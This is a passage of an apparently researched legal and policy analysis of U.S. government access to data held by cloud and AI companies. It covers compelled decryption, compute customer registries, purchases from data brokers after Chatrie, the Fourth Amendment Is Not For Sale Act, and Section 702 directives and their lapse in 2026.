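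Lu argues that an order to build a tool for decrypting customers' work would also compel speech. Apple made this argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted it to write software that would unlock a dead attacker's iPhone, but the FBI got into the phone another way and no court settled the question. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment covers encryption source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Lu reasons that a cloud provider also expresses its privacy promises through its security software, and that a general backdoor would expose too many innocent customers to survive strict review.

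This is the weakest part of her case. Many courts distinguish code that people read from code that only makes a machine work, and a decryption tool on a provider's servers would normally be the second kind. The provider could build the tool and still criticise the law in public. Since 1994, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act has required telephone companies to design their networks so that police can wiretap them. But the act generally does not make phone companies decrypt messages when only the customer has the key, which shows that Congress can require help without ordering a backdoor.

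A provider would have a better chance of winning on statutory grounds than under the First Amendment. In a separate iPhone case in Brooklyn in 2016, a magistrate judge refused to order Apple's help because Congress had not authorised such an order. A provider could raise the same objection if the Commerce Department relied on general emergency powers to require decryption. If Congress expressly required it by statute, the provider would lose that objection and be left with the less certain First Amendment claim.

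### What officials could do with a customer registry

Even a registry built entirely from billing records would show the government who is training large models, how much they spend and when they expect to finish. Officials could use it to single out a university group whose research embarrassed an agency, or a company that competed with a political ally. Without bringing charges, they might be able to stop a project that depends on rented chips by opening an investigation, delaying an exemption or calling the provider.

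The 2024 proposal would have let the Secretary exempt particular providers and types of customer, and restrict accounts from foreign countries or people linked to malicious activity. Egan and Heim's scheme would have let the government define the profiles that providers had to report. Each power has a legitimate use, but an official could also use it against foreign-born researchers or against developers who publish their models' weights.

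The Supreme Court has recognised this danger in cases about membership and donor lists. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), it struck down a California rule that required charities to give the state the names of their major donors. The state had collected tens of thousands of lists but rarely used them to start investigations, and had accidentally put many of them online. The ruling rests on freedom of association, so an ordinary business could not easily use it against a compute registry, but a research group or advocacy organisation might, if it could show that reporting would deter people from working with it.

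Careful design can prevent much of this abuse, although each safeguard costs the government some information.

| Possible abuse | Narrower design | What the government gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Officials search the registry for critics or for an ally's competitors | Providers report account numbers and totals, and reveal a name only under a court order | Speed in identifying a developer |
| An agency uses the data for tax or immigration cases | A statute limits the data to enforcing the compute rule | Evidence of unrelated offences |
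| Officials define "high-risk" customers to suit a political aim | One published numerical threshold applies to everyone | The power to act on suspicion about a small customer |
| A leak exposes companies' plans | Reports give broad ranges, and the agency deletes them after a fixed time | A detailed history of each customer |
| The government demands more data in secret | The customer gets notice and can object before an independent judge | Surprise |

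The most helpful safeguard would be to withhold customers' names until a court orders their release. The government would still learn that someone had passed the threshold, but would have to explain to a judge why it needed the name. Providers could check customers against sanctions lists themselves, as banks do, so the government would learn about customers on a list without the provider reporting everyone else.

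Lu also suggests that hardware could replace some disclosure by counting a customer's operations and proving to a regulator that the total stayed below a limit, without revealing anything about the data. The signed statements used in confidential computing already work in a similar way. The hardware would still have trouble with customers who split their work between providers, and it would not measure danger directly. Lu acknowledges that the facts easiest to collect without invading privacy may not be the best indicators of risk.

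### Making developers report on themselves

Some states get information about powerful models from their developers rather than from cloud providers. California's law on the most advanced models applies to developers who train models with more than 10^26 operations. The largest developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and send the state summaries of their risk assessments. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act. In 2024, California's legislature voted to make operators of large computing clusters identify customers who bought enough computing power to train such a model, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

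Self-reporting avoids most of the Fourth Amendment problems. Nobody searches a customer's files, and the company describing the model is the one that knows what it can do. *Shultz* supports making businesses report on their own affairs, and corporations cannot invoke the privilege against self-incrimination. Developers could still object under the First Amendment if a state demanded opinions on contested subjects, as the platforms did in *X Corp.*

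A developer can lie or fail to report, but its cloud provider's bills offer an independent check. If a company tells the state that it has trained nothing above 10^26 operations, an investigator with reason to doubt that claim can subpoena the company's cloud invoices for the year. A bill for 69 million chip-hours would justify asking what the chips were for, though it would not prove the company lied.

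## Government purchases of personal data from brokers

An agency that would need a warrant to demand someone's location history can often buy similar records from a data broker, a company that collects personal information from many businesses and sells it. No judge approves the purchase, and the person the records describe is unlikely to learn of it. *Chatrie* has made the practice harder to defend, but it did not settle whether the Fourth Amendment applies when the government buys the records.

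### From an app to an agency

The data usually comes from an ordinary phone app, such as a weather app that someone allows to read their location for the local forecast. *Surveillance for Sale* (Resch) describes two ways the location can reach a broker. The broker may pay the app's developer to include the broker's code, which copies the phone's coordinates, sometimes even when the app is closed. Alternatively, the broker may collect the coordinates from advertising auctions, in which an app sends details of the phone to many potential advertisers, who bid within milliseconds to show an advertisement. Losing bidders can keep the details they received. *The Government Uses Targeted Advertising to Track Your Location* (Cohen and Hongo, 2026) draws on a document in which Customs and Border Protection (CBP) acknowledged that some of its location data came from these auctions.

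Other brokers combine the records and resell them. Gravy Analytics gathered location data for commercial customers, and its subsidiary Venntel sold it to government agencies. Another contractor, Babel Street, put Venntel's data into a tool called Locate X. An analyst can draw a boundary on a map, see which phones were inside it at a chosen time, and trace their movements for weeks before and after. This is a much broader search than the one police needed Google's help to run in *Chatrie*.

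Instead of a name, the records carry an advertising identifier, a string of characters that lets advertisers recognise a phone. This gives the phone's owner little anonymity, because the addresses where a phone usually spends the night and the day are often enough to identify its owner. De Montjoye and colleagues found in 2013 that four points, each a time and a place, were enough to single out 95% of the people in a dataset of 1.5 million.

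### What agencies have bought

Most of what the public knows comes from lawsuits, procurement records and journalists. Resch lists these contracts among others:

| Buyer | Seller or product | Main type of data | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug Enforcement Administration | Venntel, 2018 (soon cancelled) | Phone locations | $25,000 |
| CBP | Venntel, 2019–2020 | Phone locations | More than $2 million |
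| CBP | Babel Street, 2020 | Phone locations | Nearly $3 million |
| FBI | Babel X, 5,000 licences, 2022 | Social media and other open sources | Up to $27 million |
| Iowa Air National Guard unit | Locate X, one year | Phone locations | Just over $35,000 |
| Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) | PenLink, 2025 | Phone locations and social media | $2.3 million |

Venntel told agencies that it covered more than 250 million devices and received over 15 billion location points a day. When the ACLU sued for records, CBP released a small sample of what it had bought. The sample contained about 336,000 points, and a third of them came from one part of the Southwest over three days.

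In September 2023, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security reported that CBP, ICE and the Secret Service had broken the department's privacy rules when they bought and used such data. CBP's logs showed more than 55,000 searches, and one employee had tracked coworkers. CBP and ICE later said they had stopped, but ICE signed the PenLink contract in autumn 2025. A document leaked in July 2026 lists smartphone location data among the tools available across ICE, according to *locate x*, Techdirt's collection of posts.

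In a report finished in January 2022 and released in June 2023, a panel advising the Director of National Intelligence found that commercially available information covered nearly everyone and included details that the government could once have obtained, if at all, only by targeting a particular person. The panel observed that billions of people were carrying tracking devices in the form of smartphones, which no government could have ordered them to do. It warned that the data could be used for blackmail, stalking and harassment, and that the intelligence agencies did not know how much of it they were buying. It recommended that the agencies catalogue their purchases and adopt stricter rules for sensitive data, but did not recommend that they stop buying it.

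The U.S. intelligence agencies agreed on a common framework in May 2024. In September 2026, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence published its first report on their purchases, with figures for sensitive data and spending. In *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement's Data-Buying Transparency?*, Sherman (2026) calls on Congress to require the same reporting from federal police agencies, which have published nothing comparable.

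It is unclear whether the FBI buys Americans' location data. On 18 March 2026, Senator Ron Wyden asked its director, Kash Patel, to commit to not doing so. Patel answered that the bureau lawfully buys commercially available information, which had produced "valuable intelligence". The Washington Times (2026) reported his answer as an admission about location data and a reversal of what his predecessor told Congress in 2023. But FedScoop's *Privacy advocates sound alarm on 'data broker loophole' used by FBI* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who said Patel "did not state the FBI is purchasing Americans' location data." The National Security Agency's policy is also in doubt. In *Wyden Calls on Senate to Reform Mass Surveillance, Protect Americans' Rights*, Wyden (2026) complained that the nominee to lead the agency would not promise to keep its past practice of not buying such data.

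### The case for buying without a warrant

Supporters of these purchases can cite *Burdeau*, which let prosecutors keep papers that a private company chose to give them. Paying a willing seller does not compel anyone. In *Maryland v. Macon* (1985), a plain-clothes detective bought two magazines from an adult bookshop, and the Supreme Court held that he had not seized them because the seller had voluntarily handed them over. Kerr concluded in *Buying Data and the Fourth Amendment* (2021) that the government may also buy location data without a warrant. The Defense Intelligence Agency likewise read *Carpenter* as not requiring a warrant for such purchases, according to a memo described in *Intelligence Analysts Use US Smartphone Location Data Without Warrants, Memo Says*.

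Senator Tom Cotton argued at Patel's hearing that if anyone else can buy the data, the FBI should be able to buy it to find a child molester or a cartel leader. He compared the data to rubbish left on the kerb, which police may search without a warrant under *California v. Greenwood* (1988).

According to the ACLU's account of a heavily redacted memo, ICE's lawyers distinguished purchased data from the records in *Carpenter* because it was tied to an advertising identifier rather than to names or phone numbers. That argument is weaker after *Chatrie*, in which Google withheld names until the last stage and the majority made no exception for the anonymous data Google supplied before then.

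### The case against

Unlike the bookseller in *Macon*, who owned the magazines, a broker sells records about other people. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, compares such a purchase to police paying a landlord for the key to a tenant's home. *Stoner* supports this comparison, since a hotel clerk who cannot let police into a guest's room surely cannot sell them entry. The comparison is imperfect because a broker has its own copy of the data and often a contract that allows it to sell.

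Cotton's comparison with rubbish is weaker. People know when they put their bins out, but few know that a weather app is sharing their location. The same tools are also not open to everyone, since Venntel designed its products for public agencies. Private groups do buy location data, and one used it to track Catholic priests, but they lack the government's powers. Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute told FedScoop that a car rental company cannot send armed agents to break down a customer's door.

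Tokson (2024), in *Government Purchases of Private Data*, disputes the assumption that the Fourth Amendment can never apply to a purchase. He notes that some government bodies have concluded it does, but most treat buying data as a lawful way around constitutional limits.

### Whether Chatrie covers a purchase

*Chatrie* can be cited both for and against requiring a warrant when police buy phone location data. Early in the opinion, Kagan wrote that police intrude on a user's privacy when they "demand the information", which a buyer does not do. But when she stated the holding, she wrote that police invade that privacy when they "access" the records. She also rejected the idea that what people share with companies through ordinary phone use can be "freely passed on to the government". In his dissent, Alito understood the new rule to require a warrant every time police access phone location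 data from a third party, which on its face would include buying it.

Dissenters often overstate rulings they dislike, and *Chatrie* did not involve a purchase, so a lower court could reasonably confine the decision to compelled disclosure. But Kagan reasoned that location records reveal so much and that users do not truly share them, and both points apply equally to data an agency buys. Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling* suggests that courts should now ask whether a person meant to share information with a company or only to have the company keep it for them. A weather app user did not mean to share location data with a broker they had never heard of.

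*Burdeau* remains the main obstacle, but it may not cover everything an agency does with the data it buys. *Jacobsen* lets officers repeat a private search but not go beyond it. A broker's computers hold billions of location points, but probably no one there has studied one person's movements. An agent who selects a phone and traces it through a month of data may be the first human to learn where its owner went. That resembles opening a file that only software has scanned, and it is harder to excuse than opening a file flagged by a hash match, because the broker's software has not identified anything illegal.

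Resch found no court that had ruled directly on a government purchase of location data by mid-2026. Defendants rarely learn of these purchases. The reported terms of Locate X barred customers from using its data to justify a warrant or citing it in court documents. An agent could therefore use the tool to find a suspect, gather fresh evidence through interviews and ordinary surveillance, and leave the tool out of the case file, a practice lawyers call parallel construction. This can also hide evidence of innocence that prosecutors have a constitutional duty to disclose, such as data placing the defendant's phone miles from the crime.

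If a defendant finds out that an agency bought the data, the good-faith exception may help prosecutors less than usual, because the agency has only its own lawyers' opinion to rely on.

### The resale gap in the Stored Communications Act

The Stored Communications Act generally bars a covered provider from giving or selling customers' records to the government, but not from selling non-content records to a private buyer. A broker that buys those records is not acting as a communications or computing service, so the Act does not bar it from selling them to the FBI. The Brennan Center for Justice, quoted by Resch, calls such data "effectively laundered through a middleman."

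The FBI would need a court order to compel an email provider to produce detailed logs of when and where a customer used an account. If the provider sold the logs to an advertising company and the FBI bought them from that company, no judge would be involved. Other privacy laws or the provider's promises might forbid the first sale, but the Stored Communications Act (SCA) would not.

The government could also buy compute records through brokers. A cloud provider could sell a market research firm a list of its largest customers and the chip-hours they used, and the firm could sell the list to the Commerce Department. The department would then have much of the customer registry it proposed in 2024 without having made a rule. Customers' contracts may prohibit the sale, but customers would have to discover it to enforce those contracts.

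### Chat logs in a merger or bankruptcy

The Stored Communications Act (SCA) protects the content of communications better than other customer records, because a covered provider needs the user's consent or another exception before giving content to anyone. In its 2025 privacy policy, OpenAI said that it did not sell personal data. But both OpenAI and Anthropic told users that their data could pass to another company in a merger or bankruptcy.

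Bankruptcy law restricts the sale of customers' personal data mainly where the bankrupt company's privacy policy prohibited it. The court must then appoint an ombudsman to advise on privacy before it can approve the sale. If the policy allows a transfer in bankruptcy, the court may not have to appoint one. When the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025 with data on about 15 million customers, the court appointed an ombudsman, and many states objected to a sale. A non-profit led by the company's co-founder bought the business for $305 million and promised to honour its privacy policies.

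A company that bought an AI lab and kept its chatbot running would have the lab's duties under the SCA. A buyer that wanted only the logs, perhaps to train its own model, might not be a provider. It would argue that users consented to the transfer when they accepted the lab's terms. If a court agreed, or decided that the SCA did not cover the chatbot, the SCA would not stop the buyer from selling the conversations to an agency.

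The Fourth Amendment objection to the government buying chat histories would be strong, since *Warshak* protects emails and a chat history can be at least as private. But someone would have to learn of the sale to raise the objection. An AI company could reduce the risk by deleting old logs and making any buyer promise not to sell the rest.

### What AI adds to purchased data

Agencies have long been able to buy more data than their staff could read. A person checking one location point per second would need about 475 years to get through the 15 billion in a single day of Venntel's data. Ordinary software can search coordinates but is much worse at understanding what people write. AI models can read messages, posts and chat logs, infer who wrote them, and connect them with a phone's movements.

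Suppose an agency buys a million chatbot conversations, and each takes an analyst five minutes to read.

- Human reading: 1,000,000 × 5 minutes = about 83,000 hours, or 42 people working for a year
- Model reading: 1,000,000 × 2,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) = 2 billion tokens, or $2,000 at $1 per million tokens

The length and price are assumptions, but even at 50 times the price, the model would cost about as much as one analyst. An agency could afford to have the model read everything instead of choosing whom to investigate.

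Combining datasets can reveal facts that none of them contains alone. A location record may show a phone near a clinic, a purchase history may include a pregnancy test, and an unsigned chat may mention a state's abortion law. A model could link all three to one woman, or wrongly to her sister at the same address. Fourth Amendment law mostly concerns how officials obtain information, not how they analyse what they already hold. *Carpenter* offers some basis for treating the combined record as more private than its parts, but courts have not settled how far that reasoning extends.

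Wyden called the purchases "particularly dangerous" because AI can comb through private information. In *FBI Says Why Get a Warrant When You Have Kash*, Uren (2026) thinks the risk of abuse was once theoretical but now feels more immediate. Defenders of the purchases could reply that the same analysis might find a kidnapped child sooner. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is partly about whether an AI company can refuse to let its models analyse bulk data on Americans.

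### The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act

Congress could ban these purchases without waiting for a court to rule. In April 2024, the House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act by 219 to 199. The bill would have barred law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying customers' records from brokers, but the Senate never voted on it.

Wyden and three other senators from both parties introduced a new version on 12 March 2026 as part of a wider surveillance bill, S. 4082. Under the U.S. Senate's *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026* (2026):

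- Federal law enforcement agencies could not pay, in money or in kind, for personal data about Americans or people in the United States.
- Data tied to a device, or supposedly anonymous, would count as personal if someone could reasonably link it to an individual.
- Agencies could not avoid the ban by using data that another government body had bought.
- Neither the data nor any evidence derived from it could be used in an investigation or a trial.
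- State and local police could keep buying, but would have to publish what they spent, the kinds of data they bought and roughly how many people it covered.

The exceptions include background checks with written consent and information that people have voluntarily made public, except their location or biometric data. Agencies could also buy large collections from which they could not reasonably remove Americans' data, but they would have to avoid searching for that data and delete any they found. They could still reimburse a company for answering a warrant or subpoena.

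The ban on using the data as evidence is much stronger than anything in the SCA and has no good-faith exception. The bill has two important gaps for AI companies. The ban applies only to data an agency pays for, so it would not cover data a lab gave away. The bill also protects individuals, so records of how much computing a corporate customer used would mostly fall outside it. Other parts of S. 4082 deal with intelligence agencies and compelled disclosure.

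The Biden administration opposed the 2024 bill because it would have denied the data to American investigators while leaving foreign governments and private companies free to buy it. That is a fair criticism of the bill's reach, but it supports restricting brokers too more than it supports letting agencies buy. Police also value purchased data because it can produce a lead when they have no suspect and too little evidence for a warrant. The bill would remove that source of leads, and its ban on purchases has no emergency exception. To help someone in danger, an agency could search data it already held or ask a phone company for an emergency disclosure, but it could not buy new data.

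S. 4082 went to the Senate Judiciary Committee. Representative Warren Davidson, a Republican, and three Democrats introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026* (2026) on the same day. Supporters hoped to attach the ban to the renewal of Section 702, a foreign intelligence law, but Congress had not enacted the ban when Section 702 expired in June. Both bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its current term ends in January 2027.

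## Section 702: compelled help from communications and cloud companies

From 2008 until it lapsed on 12 June 2026, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) let intelligence agencies make American companies hand over the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each person. Unlike a data broker, which sells to the government by choice, a company that received a Section 702 directive had to obey it or challenge it in a secret court. Collection continues under orders issued before the lapse. This collection includes messages that Americans exchange with those foreigners, and courts disagree about whether the FBI needs a warrant to search the messages by an American's name.

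### How a directive reaches a company

FISA originally required an individual court order for most foreign intelligence surveillance inside the United States. To get one, the government had to show probable cause that the target was a foreign power or its agent. After the attacks of September 2001, President George W. Bush authorised secret programmes that bypassed this requirement. Journalists exposed one of them in 2005. Officials then asked Congress to loosen the law, arguing that they should not need a court order to read a foreigner's email merely because an American company handled it. Congress passed a temporary measure in 2007 and Section 702 in 2008.

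Under Section 702, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence submit certifications each year to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, whose 11 judges the Chief Justice selects from the federal trial courts. A certification describes the kind of intelligence the agencies want and their rules for choosing targets, protecting Americans' information, and searching what they collect. The court has approved four subjects: foreign governments and related entities, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction, and drugs.

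The judges approve the rules but not the individual targets. Agency staff choose a foreigner they reasonably believe is abroad and expect to have useful information, then identify an email address or telephone number the person uses. They do not have to suspect the person of a crime. Under one method, PRISM, the government gives that identifier to a company, which must turn over messages to and from it. Under a second method, upstream collection, equipment scans internet traffic entering and leaving the country for the same identifiers.

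The court sometimes refuses to approve certifications. In February 2025, it refused to approve the drugs certification until the National Security Agency (NSA) and the CIA tightened their rules on Americans' information, and it approved an amended version in April. But Goitein (2026), a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the court hears only from the government in too many cases.

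### Searches for Americans

The agencies may not target Americans, but they keep the messages Americans exchange with targets. They call this incidental collection. The government has declined to estimate how many such messages there are. The agencies generally store the data for at least five years and can search it for a particular American's name, telephone number or email address.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2026) reports the following totals in its annual statistics. The FBI's years run from December to November.

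| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated foreign targets | 268,590 | 291,824 | 349,823 |
| FBI search terms for Americans | 57,094 | 5,518 | 7,413 |
| Search terms for Americans at the NSA, CIA and National Counterterrorism Center | 3,755 | 7,845 | 7,724 |
| NSA searches of metadata alone for Americans | 8,358 | 6,444 | 8,328 |

The number of targets rose by 20% in 2025. The FBI's searches rose by a third, which ODNI calls a slight increase, but remained far below the 119,383 reported for 2022. The FBI receives data on about 3% of targets, those relevant to its national security investigations. Its search count may overstate the number of Americans involved, because one person can account for several search terms and the FBI counts all 50 searches in a batch of 50 even if only one American is included.

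The figures also omit some searches. One FBI system had a filter that let agents pick a name from a list of people in contact with a target and read that person's messages. The FBI did not count these as searches, so nobody knows how many there were. CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit — and can’t explain* (2026) quotes Glenn Gerstell, the NSA's former top lawyer, who thinks most of these searches would have complied with the rules but concedes that no data exists to prove it. In March 2026 the secret court reportedly ruled that the FBI must count such filtering as a search when agents use it to find information on Americans. The Trump administration planned to appeal.

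The government has not published that ruling. A 2024 law gives officials 180 days to review the court's significant opinions for release, and that period ended in September. In an October article, *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, Laperruque (2026) accuses the administration of breaking the law to hide its misconduct.

### United States v. Hasbajrami

Agents arrested Agron Hasbajrami, a lawful permanent resident of the United States, in September 2011 as he tried to board a flight to Turkey on his way to Pakistan. He pleaded guilty to attempting to support terrorists and received a 15-year sentence. While he was in prison, the government revealed that some of its evidence had come from Section 702 surveillance. He withdrew his plea, asked the court to suppress the evidence and lost. He then pleaded guilty again on condition that he could appeal.

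The Second Circuit (2019) upheld the collection itself, reasoning that if agents may lawfully read a foreigner's email without a warrant, they do not need one when an American writes to that foreigner. The Ninth and Tenth Circuits have also upheld this incidental collection. But the Second Circuit treated a later search for the American's messages as a separate event under the Fourth Amendment. It worried that agents could search a vast store of messages for anyone they liked, much as officers once used general warrants, and sent the case back for the trial court to examine the searches.

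In January 2025 the trial court became the first to hold that such searches presumptively require a warrant. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026) explains that the government relied on a foreign intelligence exception, which applies when getting a warrant would hinder urgent national security work. The judge rejected this argument because agents had searched for Hasbajrami's messages over many months, and she found it "simply inconceivable" that a warrant would have frustrated their aims. But she admitted the evidence because agents in 2011 had followed court-approved rules in good faith.

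The Second Circuit heard a further appeal on 28 April 2026, according to the ACLU (2026), which filed a brief supporting Hasbajrami's position. No decision had appeared by early December. The secret court held in 2024 that the procedures it approved satisfy the Fourth Amendment without a warrant. An agent in New York may therefore follow that court's rules, and another court may still exclude the evidence.

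The Supreme Court held in *Riley v. California* (2014) that police who lawfully seize a phone still need a warrant to read what is on it. That counts against the government's best argument, which is that searching its own database collects nothing new. *Chatrie* also helps Hasbajrami somewhat, because Kagan treated the power to pick one person's records out of a complete log as part of the intrusion. But a company still held the records in that case, while the government already had Hasbajrami's emails.

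Intelligence officials also object that they often search for an American at the start of an inquiry, before they have probable cause. This is a problem when the American may be a victim, such as a company that foreign hackers have attacked. In 2025 the FBI categorized about 800 of its search terms as relating to potential victims, while about 3,900 concerned people it was already investigating. Congress could let agents search for potential victims with their consent and require a warrant for suspects. An earlier, narrower requirement is a poor precedent. From 2018 to 2024 the law required the FBI to get a court order before reading results in some criminal investigations, and Goitein says the FBI never complied.

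### Which companies must help

Before 2024, the government could send a directive to an "electronic communication service provider". The term covered telephone companies, email services, remote computing services and any other communication service provider with access to communications as they were sent or stored. It therefore already included cloud companies that rented storage and processing to the public.

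The law applied less clearly to companies that only housed other firms' servers. In 2022 the secret court ruled that one unnamed company did not fit the definition and did not have to obey its directive, and a special appeals court agreed in 2023. The New York Times later reported that the dispute concerned data centres used for cloud computing, though the government has never formally confirmed this.

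Congress responded in April 2024 with the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act. This extended Section 702 to "any other service provider" with access to equipment that "is being or may be used" to send or store communications, even if the company provides no communication service and has no access to the messages themselves (Congressional Research Service, *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act*, 2025). The act exempts businesses that serve primarily as hotels, homes, community facilities or restaurants.

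Critics read those words literally, so that they cover an office landlord with access to tenants' wiring or a repair firm with access to customers' computers. The exemptions support this reading, because Congress would not have needed to exclude restaurants from a definition that covered only data centres. On the narrower reading, the change only closed the gap that the secret court had found. The Biden administration promised to apply the new definition only to the kind of company that had prompted the change. CyberScoop reports that the Trump administration has made no such promise, and that Senator Mark Warner tried and failed to write the limit into law.

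| Company | Before 2024 | Since 2024, read broadly | Since 2024, read narrowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider renting storage and processing to the public | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Data centre that only houses other firms' servers | Not covered, if the reports about the 2022 ruling are right | Covered | Covered |
| AI company running a chatbot | Covered if it provides a communication or remote computing service | Covered | Same as before 2024 |
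| Office landlord with access to tenants' equipment | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |

No court has publicly ruled on whether Section 702 covers AI companies. FISA borrows its definitions of communication and remote computing services from the Stored Communications Act (SCA), so the uncertainty about whether the SCA covers chatbots applies to FISA too. But even if a court decides that the SCA does not cover ChatGPT, OpenAI could receive a directive under the broad reading, because it certainly has access to equipment that stores communications. The literal wording favours the government, so a company resisting a directive would have to persuade the court that Congress intended a much narrower meaning.

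The change matters even to an AI lab that never receives a directive, because the government could serve one on the owner of the building where the lab keeps its servers. A directive can require a company to provide facilities and assistance as well as data, and to protect the secrecy of the operation, so the lab might not find out. Encryption would limit what agents could read if the building's owner did not hold the keys.

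### The lapse and the attempt to renew

The 2024 law was due to expire on 20 April 2026. Congress passed short extensions but could not agree on a longer one, and Section 702 lapsed on 12 June. One obstacle was the proposed warrant requirement. Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that another was President Trump's choice of Bill Pulte, a housing official loyal to him, as temporary head of the intelligence agencies, which lost the law much of its Democratic support.

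The lapse did not stop collection. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing orders and directives remain in force until they expire. The secret court can still hold a company in contempt for disobeying one, and a company that complies keeps its protection from lawsuits. The court approved the current certifications in March 2026 for one year, and the Brennan Center calculates that collection can continue until 17 March 2027. A company that received its first directive after June could argue that the government no longer had the power to issue it. The government would probably answer that the March authorisation includes that power.

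If Congress does nothing, the agencies will generally need an individual order, based on probable cause, for each target whose messages they collect inside the United States. They could not obtain orders for 350,000 people. In June two Republican committee chairmen, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, asked the administration to find other ways to collect the intelligence and, if necessary, to draft an executive order authorising surveillance to fill the gap. Such an order would revive the dispute over presidential power that Congress passed FISA to settle.

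In November the Attorney General and the heads of national intelligence and the CIA urged Congress to restore the law, warning that delay would endanger lives. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, proposed attaching it to the annual defence bill, according to *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026). Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, also wanted to act before the new Congress meets in January, because he expected the new Congress to pass "a very different 702". Wyden opposed renewal without major reforms, and more than 25 civil society groups objected to attaching it to the defence bill.

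*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), published on 4 December, says Congress was still weighing the restoration, with no confirmed decision on whether to include it in the defence bill. The officials' warning would be more persuasive if collection were about to stop, but Congress has until mid-March to debate the warrant requirement openly.

### Why constitutional claims rarely reach a ruling

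Hasbajrami could challenge the searches only because prosecutors eventually told him about them. Most people whose messages the agencies collect never face trial, and the companies must keep directives secret. A company may publish how many national security demands it receives, but only in broad ranges.

In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups argued that Section 702 was unconstitutional. They often spoke to people abroad whom the government was likely to target, and some had paid to travel rather than risk a telephone call. The Supreme Court ruled, five to four, that they lacked standing, the right to bring a case, which requires an injury that has already happened or is "certainly impending". They could not prove that the government would intercept their conversations, because that information was secret. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting,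 thought interception was at least as likely as most future events that courts treat as probable.

The majority said its ruling would not shield the law from review, because prosecutors would have to notify defendants before using evidence from the surveillance and companies could challenge directives. The government had given the Court the same assurance about defendants, but prosecutors were not notifying people when Section 702 had led them to other evidence. The practice changed only after Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked details of the surveillance in June 2013. Hasbajrami received his notice in 2014. *How the Government Misled the Supreme Court on Warrantless Wiretapping*, published in The Nation, one of the plaintiffs, called on the government to correct the record.

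Plaintiffs can lose even with good evidence of surveillance. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, used official disclosures and expert testimony to argue that upstream collection must capture some of its enormous internet traffic. In 2021 the Fourth Circuit found this evidence sufficient to contest standing, but dismissed the case under the state secrets privilege, which lets the government withhold evidence whose disclosure would harm national security. A judge may end a lawsuit that cannot proceed without that evidence. The Supreme Court declined to hear Wikimedia's appeal.

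Suing the company instead is no easier. In 2006 Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, revealed that the company had copied internet traffic into a secret room in San Francisco for the NSA. Customers filed dozens of lawsuits against telephone companies. Congress ended them with the same 2008 law that created Section 702. The law required courts to dismiss a case if the Attorney General certified either that the company had not helped or that it had acted on a written assurance that the programme was lawful and authorised by the president. This immunity covered past conduct. The Ninth Circuit upheld it in 2011, and the claims against the companies failed without a ruling on whether the surveillance had been legal.

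Supporters of immunity had a fair point that a company should not face ruin for trusting a written assurance from the government. But a company that expects immunity has little financial reason to question officials' requests. Section 702 gives the same protection to any company that obeys a directive, and the government pays the company's costs of complying.

A company can challenge a directive in the secret court and rely on its customers' Fourth Amendment rights as well as its own. Only a few challenges are publicly known, though others may remain classified. Yahoo resisted directives issued under the 2007 law, and the government threatened it with fines starting at $250,000 a day. Yahoo lost in 2008, in a decision that recognised the foreign intelligence exception. It could not say publicly that it was the challenger until 2013. Another company lost a challenge in 2014. The challenger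 in the 2022 case won, but Congress changed the definition within a year of the appeal ruling.

Europeans took a different route and obtained a ruling from the EU's Court of Justice. Max Schrems, an Austrian campaigner, complained to Ireland's privacy regulator that Facebook was sending his data to the United States, where Section 702 applied. He did not have to prove that the NSA had read his data. In 2020 the court struck down the main agreement on such transfers because American law neither limited the surveillance to what was strictly necessary nor gave Europeans an effective remedy. The United States has since created a body to review complaints from people in approved countries, and the EU has adopted a new agreement.

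### Records that AI companies keep for safety

An AI lab might keep conversations about dangerous pathogens for two years so that its staff can spot someone planning an attack. Weapons of mass destruction are among the subjects the secret court has approved, so a foreign biologist who took part in some of those conversations from abroad could become a target. The government could direct the lab to hand over the account's messages, including some the lab would otherwise have deleted. The lab could not tell the user, and it could not refuse on the grounds of its privacy policy.

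Section 702 does not authorise the reverse prompt searches that police might seek with a warrant. Agencies must begin with a particular foreign target and an identifier such as an email address, so they could not lawfully demand every conversation a lab flagged. Most chatbot conversations involve only one person, which should reduce incidental collection. But a target can be an organisation, such as a foreign bank or airline with links to its government. If it runs its customer service on an American model, its account may contain thousands of conversations with Americans, which agents could later search by name.

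Compute monitoring would make targeting easier in another way. The agencies must have reason to believe that a target is foreign and abroad, and a know-your-customer rule would require cloud providers to verify this. Even if a regulator collected the records only to learn who was training large models, an intelligence agency investigating a foreign state's laboratory could then use a directive to seek the laboratory's files from the same provider.

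A statute that created a monitoring system could forbid other uses of its records, but the ban would have to explicitly cover intelligence directives, and a later Congress could repeal it. Technical limits, such as deleting logs early and leaving encryption keys with customers, are harder to undo. They would also protect users abroad. The warrant requirement pending in Congress would not help those users, because it covers only searches for Americans.

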